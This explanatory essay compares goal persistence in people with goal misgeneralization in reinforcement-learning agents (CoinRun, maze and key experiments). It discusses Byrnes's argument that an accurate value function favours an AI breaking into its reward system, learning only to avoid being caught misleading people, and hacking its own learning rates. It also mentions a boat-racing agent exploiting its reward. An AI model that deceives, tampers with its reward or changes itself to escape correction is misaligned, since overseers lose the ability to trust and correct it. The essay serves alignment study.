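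People tend to stick to a goal once they have adopted it. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people planned a route to one of two equally distant targets, and an apparently random disruption then moved them closer to the other one. Most kept going to the original target, although switching would have been faster. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that this persistence is often useful because it saves mental effort, protects a plan from distraction and keeps people motivated when no tangible reward is near. But it can also lead people to keep a badly chosen goal despite considerable contrary evidence.

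The dispute affects how much a fixed reward signal guarantees. If Byrnes is right, goals are learned values and can drift or misgeneralize like other learned values. If Juechems and Summerfield are right, learning supplies part of the reward itself, so protecting the innate circuits protects only the innate part of the reward.

### Telling a new reward from an old one

The two accounts are hard to separate because both give the same prediction error. Suppose a goal image appears after a correct key press whose value is still 0, and γ = 1. If the image is itself a reward of 1, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If it gives no reward but has a learned value of 1, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Researchers could not tell these cases apart from a brain scan at that moment, so the reward-like signals that McDougle and colleagues found fit both accounts.

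The accounts differ on what should happen next. If the image has only a cached value and nothing good follows it, the next error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and its value should fade over repeated trials. If the image is a reward in its own right, it should keep its effect. But a lasting effect would not settle which account is right, because a person who remembers the instructions can infer the image's value again each time. That inference may depend on an older reward, such as the experimenter's approval or the satisfaction of being right.

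A stronger test would remove the suspected older reward and see whether the goal still trained new behaviour. Itzkovitch and colleagues came close to this. The preference people learned with a money cue was gone a month after training ended, as expected if it depended on the money. The preference learned with a neutral cue remained, so it either needed no further reward or depended on one the researchers hadn't removed.

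Differences between people could also help test whether innate drives are the source of goals. Byrnes notes that some sociopaths understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If goals come from innate drives, people who lack a drive from birth should rarely develop the goals that depend on it, however often they see others pursue them. If they adopted those goals anyway, and kept them when nobody was watching and they had nothing else to gain, that would be evidence for a new source of reward. Researchers would have to specify in advance which goals depend on which drive, because otherwise a defender of innate drives could always explain the result afterwards by naming another drive.

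## The same gap in AI agents with a fixed reward

Programmers write the rule that produces an AI agent's reward, and researchers can read the agent's learned values directly instead of inferring them from dopamine or brain scans. Even when learning cannot change the rule, agents have learned to pursue something other than what it rewards.

### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored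 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The experiment is old and used a small network, and AI agents have since become much more capable. It remains one of the clearest examples because the researchers could examine the agent's internal workings.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for getting it in passing. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

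Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow, which is the agent's V. They compared this estimate across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. All the reward in training had come from the coin, but the coin and the end wall had always appeared together, so the rewards were consistent with valuing either one, just as a young rat's meals were consistent with more than one rule about food.

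The actor had learned something different again. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic should have stayed there. Instead, the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The fixed reward had not produced the right V, and because the actor did not follow V, even a correct critic would not have guaranteed the right behaviour.

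Nothing could correct these errors during the test because the agent was no longer learning. If training had continued, the agent would have reached walls with no coin beside them and received no reward, and the critic's value for the wall would have fallen. Continued learning corrects most overestimates of value in this way.

### How much variety an agent needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of a level also learned to find them anywhere in the level.

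Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then tested it with the cheese in random places, and it still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. So there is no general answer to how much variety is enough.

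The wrong goal can also be an object rather than a place. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line was tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it even tried to collect the on-screen pictures of keys that showed what it already had. Keys had been useful only for getting reward, but the agent pursued them even when this reduced its reward.

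Such an agent might not have a goal at all and might just be repeating a routine. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires both that the agent gets little reward in the new situation and that pursuit of some goal explains its path better than a fixed routine does. In a simple grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when it started from a new place, the probability was 0.07. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how little reward the agent must get. This leaves some cases undecided, though the agent that ran past the coin is hardly one of them.

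### When the revealing cases are rare

In the 2% experiment, training included enough levels to separate the coin from the wall. In a more complicated world, such cases may be much rarer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences of that rarity.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in 1,000. If the agent always runs to the corner, its average reward is at most 0.001 below the best possible. Real training is never perfect, so suppose it ends once the average is within 0.01 of the best. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner would meet that standard, but it could miss nearly all the reward in a world where the cheese is elsewhere in 99% of mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that standard training permits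 this outcome whenever the cases that distinguish the two goals are no more common than the margin of error that training tolerates. They did not show that training will produce it, because that depends on which goals the agent finds easier to learn.

The alternative uses *regret*, which is the reward the best possible agent would get in a maze minus the reward this agent gets. A second program looks for mazes where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on them. An agent that always runs to the corner has a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the program keeps giving it such mazes until it goes for the cheese. If an agent's worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its average reward is also within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes.

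That guarantee applies to an idealized version of the method. In experiments, agents trained on random mazes learned the wrong goal, and agents trained with existing regret-based methods were more robust but still sometimes learned it. Animals have no such program to choose their experiences and partly choose their own. Solomon's dogs chose experiences that could not correct what they had learned.

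*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and an evaluator that judges whether they can reach each one. Rejecting unreachable targets can reduce both incompetence and the pursuit of wrong goals. It would probably help the CoinRun agent less, because that agent's mistaken target was easy to reach.

The regret method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare cases it seeks out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, because designers can easily get the reward wrong in situations they hardly thought about. If they do, training that brings an agent's goal closer to the reward in every corner case would also teach the agent those mistakes.

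### Updating desires too little or too much

Byrnes's argument about brain-like AI centres on this tension. He is describing a kind of system that nobody has built yet. Like his model of the brain, it would have a fixed reward function, a learned model of the world and a learned value function that evaluates plans. He doesn't extend the argument directly to today's chatbots, which he thinks get most of their abilities by imitating human writing.

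In *The technical alignment problem*, he divides the designers' task in two. *Outer alignment* means that the reward function gives more reward when the AI does what its designers intended. *Inner alignment* means that the learned value function judges a plan according to the reward it would really bring. The CoinRun agent failed at the second. An agent in a boat-racing game called Coast Runners failed at the first: it collected points by spinning in circles while on fire, instead of finishing the race. (The terms come from a 2019 paper about a somewhat different case, in which a process such as evolution produces a system that then does its own learning.)

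*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the same two failures in terms of how much an AI's desires change. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. If its desires change too little in response to reward, it keeps any wrong generalizations it started with. If they change until they completely match the reward function, they match its flaws too. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, an AI might learn to get approval by threatening people's families.

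Byrnes doubts that designers could rely on stopping the updates after an AI has learned what they meant but before it has learned to exploit the flaws, because the good desire may not come first. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the penalty comes from the annoyance of the person who catches it. Stopping early would then preserve the desire not to get caught.

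Stopping also makes the result depend on accidents, such as which desires the AI acquired first. Byrnes considers it a more serious problem that desires rest on vague concepts. People who wonder whether some strange new way of life counts as "human flourishing" can imagine it and notice how they react, which draws on their innate responses. An AI that had learned the concept but lacked those responses would have only its past associations to go on. A person's innate reward signal therefore continues to help them judge new cases after early training.

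### Why an accurate value function favours seizing the reward

The extreme case of exploiting a flaw is taking control of the reward itself. Byrnes argues that better learning leads an agent towards this behaviour rather than correcting it.

Suppose an AI can earn a reward of 1 a day by doing its job for 100 days, for a total of 100. It could instead spend ten days trying to break into the system that issues its rewards, with a 50% chance of success. If it succeeded, it could set its reward to 1,000 a day for the remaining 90 days. The second plan is worth 0.5 × 90 × 1,000 = 45,000 on average. A perfectly accurate value function must rate this plan higher, because it only predicts reward and the plan brings more on average. To keep the AI at work, a value function would have to underestimate the second plan by more than 44,900.

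By Byrnes's definitions, such an underestimate is a failure of inner alignment, so correcting it improves inner alignment. He accepts this but still calls the correction bad, because it moves the AI away from what its designers wanted. He concludes that designers should judge each change in the value function by whether it brings the AI closer to their intentions, even if the change makes reward predictions less accurate.

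Protecting the reward rule from the learning algorithm does not solve this, because the algorithm can still lead the AI to value an action that rewrites the rule. A rat can similarly learn to press a lever that stimulates its brain.

The argument requires the AI to know or guess that tampering with its reward would increase the reward it receives. An AI that had never tried this would have no direct experience to learn from. But the usual guarantee that a learner will find the best action requires it to keep trying every action, which here would include tampering.

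### Social drives that update only in company

Byrnes thinks human social instincts partly escape the dilemma. He imagines being offered a button that would destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens and give his wife a bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know and no alien could punish him. He contrasts this with an AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour. If it gains by breaking rules without getting caught, it learns that breaking rules in secret is good.

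His explanation begins with innate detectors in the brainstem for signs of other people, such as faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. A learned model predicts when these detectors will respond. The model learns only when a person is present, but it stays active when nobody is there, so the thought of someone suffering can still trigger an unpleasant innate reaction.

Suppose a man feels a learned discomfort of −1 at the thought of cheating a friend. He cheats the friend 20 times in secret and never sees the friend distressed. If he learned from each occasion that cheating causes no distress, with a learning rate of α = 0.1, the discomfort would shrink to −1 × 0.9²⁰, or about −0.12. If the learning rate were zero while the friend was away, the discomfort would stay at −1.

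This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes calls his account oversimplified. The arrangement would also keep mistakes from being corrected, as in his explanation of spider phobia. A person who had learned to despise a group of people and then avoided them would have no chance to update that feeling.

Readers of his post also questioned how much human decency depends on such instincts. One expected at least 1% to 5% of people to keep pressing the button, and thought that fear of punishment and dependence on others explain more of people's good behaviour. Byrnes largely agreed. He uses human kindness only to show that a learning system can care about others when it gains nothing from doing so, and does not claim that most people would care in every case.

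Even a faithful copy of these drives might not make an AI safe. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers several ways it could fail. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Its honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that would not exist between humans and a far more capable AI, or its long-term aims might gradually crowd out such virtues.

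### Turner's view that reward need not become the goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not necessarily come to want reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which shapes what the agent pursues without making reward its goal. An agent rewarded for picking up litter may come to care about picking up litter. It would then have no reason to seize control of its reward, and might avoid doing so if that would stop it from picking up litter.

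The CoinRun agent fits this view. Reward had trained it to run to the right, and it kept doing so when that no longer brought the most reward. People fit it too, since most who know that heroin is intensely rewarding don't want to try it. On this view, the gap between reward and learned value can be useful. Byrnes cites another 2022 essay by Turner as an example of the hopeful case, in which an AI acquires good motivations early and then protects them from further change.

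Turner and Quintin Pope developed related ideas into *shard theory*, an account of how values form in people and AI systems. Pope said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that a clearer idea of what human values are and how they arise would help anyone hoping to align AI with them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge agrees with Turner that many reinforcement learning agents do not maximise reward, but does not think this is true of all of them. Millidge distinguishes between agents that have used reward to learn useful habits and agents that search for the actions with the highest reward. Go-playing systems such as AlphaGo do both. Millidge also points out that some simple learning algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward, but acknowledges that the proofs do not hold for the large networks and modified algorithms that people use in practice.

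These positions conflict less than they seem to. AlphaGo's search maximises its chance of winning within a model of the board, and that model contains no computer to tamper with. Byrnes's dilemma arises for an AI that judges plans by the reward they would bring and also understands the mechanism that produces that reward. Turner's argument gives good reason to doubt that training always produces an AI that judges plans this way, but it does not rule out designers building one that does, as Byrnes expects them to with a brain-like AI.

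### Morality learned from culture

One reader replied to Byrnes that people learn much of their morality from their culture and extend it by reasoning, rather than getting it from innate social instincts. Ideas they first meet as arguments can eventually become things they feel. The reader's examples include utilitarianism, the view that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and the rejection of slavery. The reader argues that before the 18th century almost nobody objected to slavery, not even people who saw slaves suffer every day. This is overstated, since the slaves themselves objected, but such wide acceptance of slavery is still a problem for the idea that seeing other people reliably teaches compassion.

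Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) similarly argues that human values exist mainly in the part of the mind that models the world through language. Culture and personal history shape the concepts there, while innate rewards help determine which of them feel good or bad. Elsewhere, Millidge suggests that people obey hunger much more reliably than morality because the hypothalamus has a drive for food but not for morality.

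Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, for instance a drive to imitate those they admire. Moral movements also draw on feelings that people already have, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice. A cause that appeals to no such feeling, such as making trees have an even number of leaves, attracts no campaigners. As for slavery, he thinks the existence of compassion is more surprising than indifference to others, which needs no special explanation because a learner with no drive to care would be expected to be indifferent.

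Both sides can be partly right, since innate drives could make some moral ideas appealing without determining which ones a society adopts. If culture supplies much of the content of morality, a fixed reward signal guarantees even less about what a person will value. The reader did not see this as bad news, and thought morality built on language and reasoning was often better than instinct alone.

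### Doubts about the comparison with the brain

Another reader objected that most of the brain's internal rewards are learned, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a signal for food. The reader concluded that designers should treat the reward function as a starting point and then teach an AI as parents teach a child. Part of this disagreement is about whether to call a learned value a reward, but the reader's larger point is about upbringing. Byrnes agreed that experience matters as well as reward, but he doubts that any upbringing could make up for a bad enough reward function. He noted that identical twins have very similar personalities, about equally so whether they grow up in the same family or in different families in the same country. This is evidence that genes matter a great deal, but it does not show that they act through reward.

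Human restraint also may not fully carry over to a more capable planner. One critic described a person whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. The person dislikes the smell but could still wear a mask and take that route. Similarly, an AI with a learned aversion to misleading people might find a way to mislead them without triggering the aversion. The critic thinks people seldom pursue their goals hard enough for this to matter much, but that a far more intelligent AI would.

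People cannot easily operate on the brain circuits that update their desires, but Byrnes points out that an AI might be able to hack into its own software and change its learning rates. It could then preserve a mistaken value even while receiving a reward signal that would otherwise correct it.
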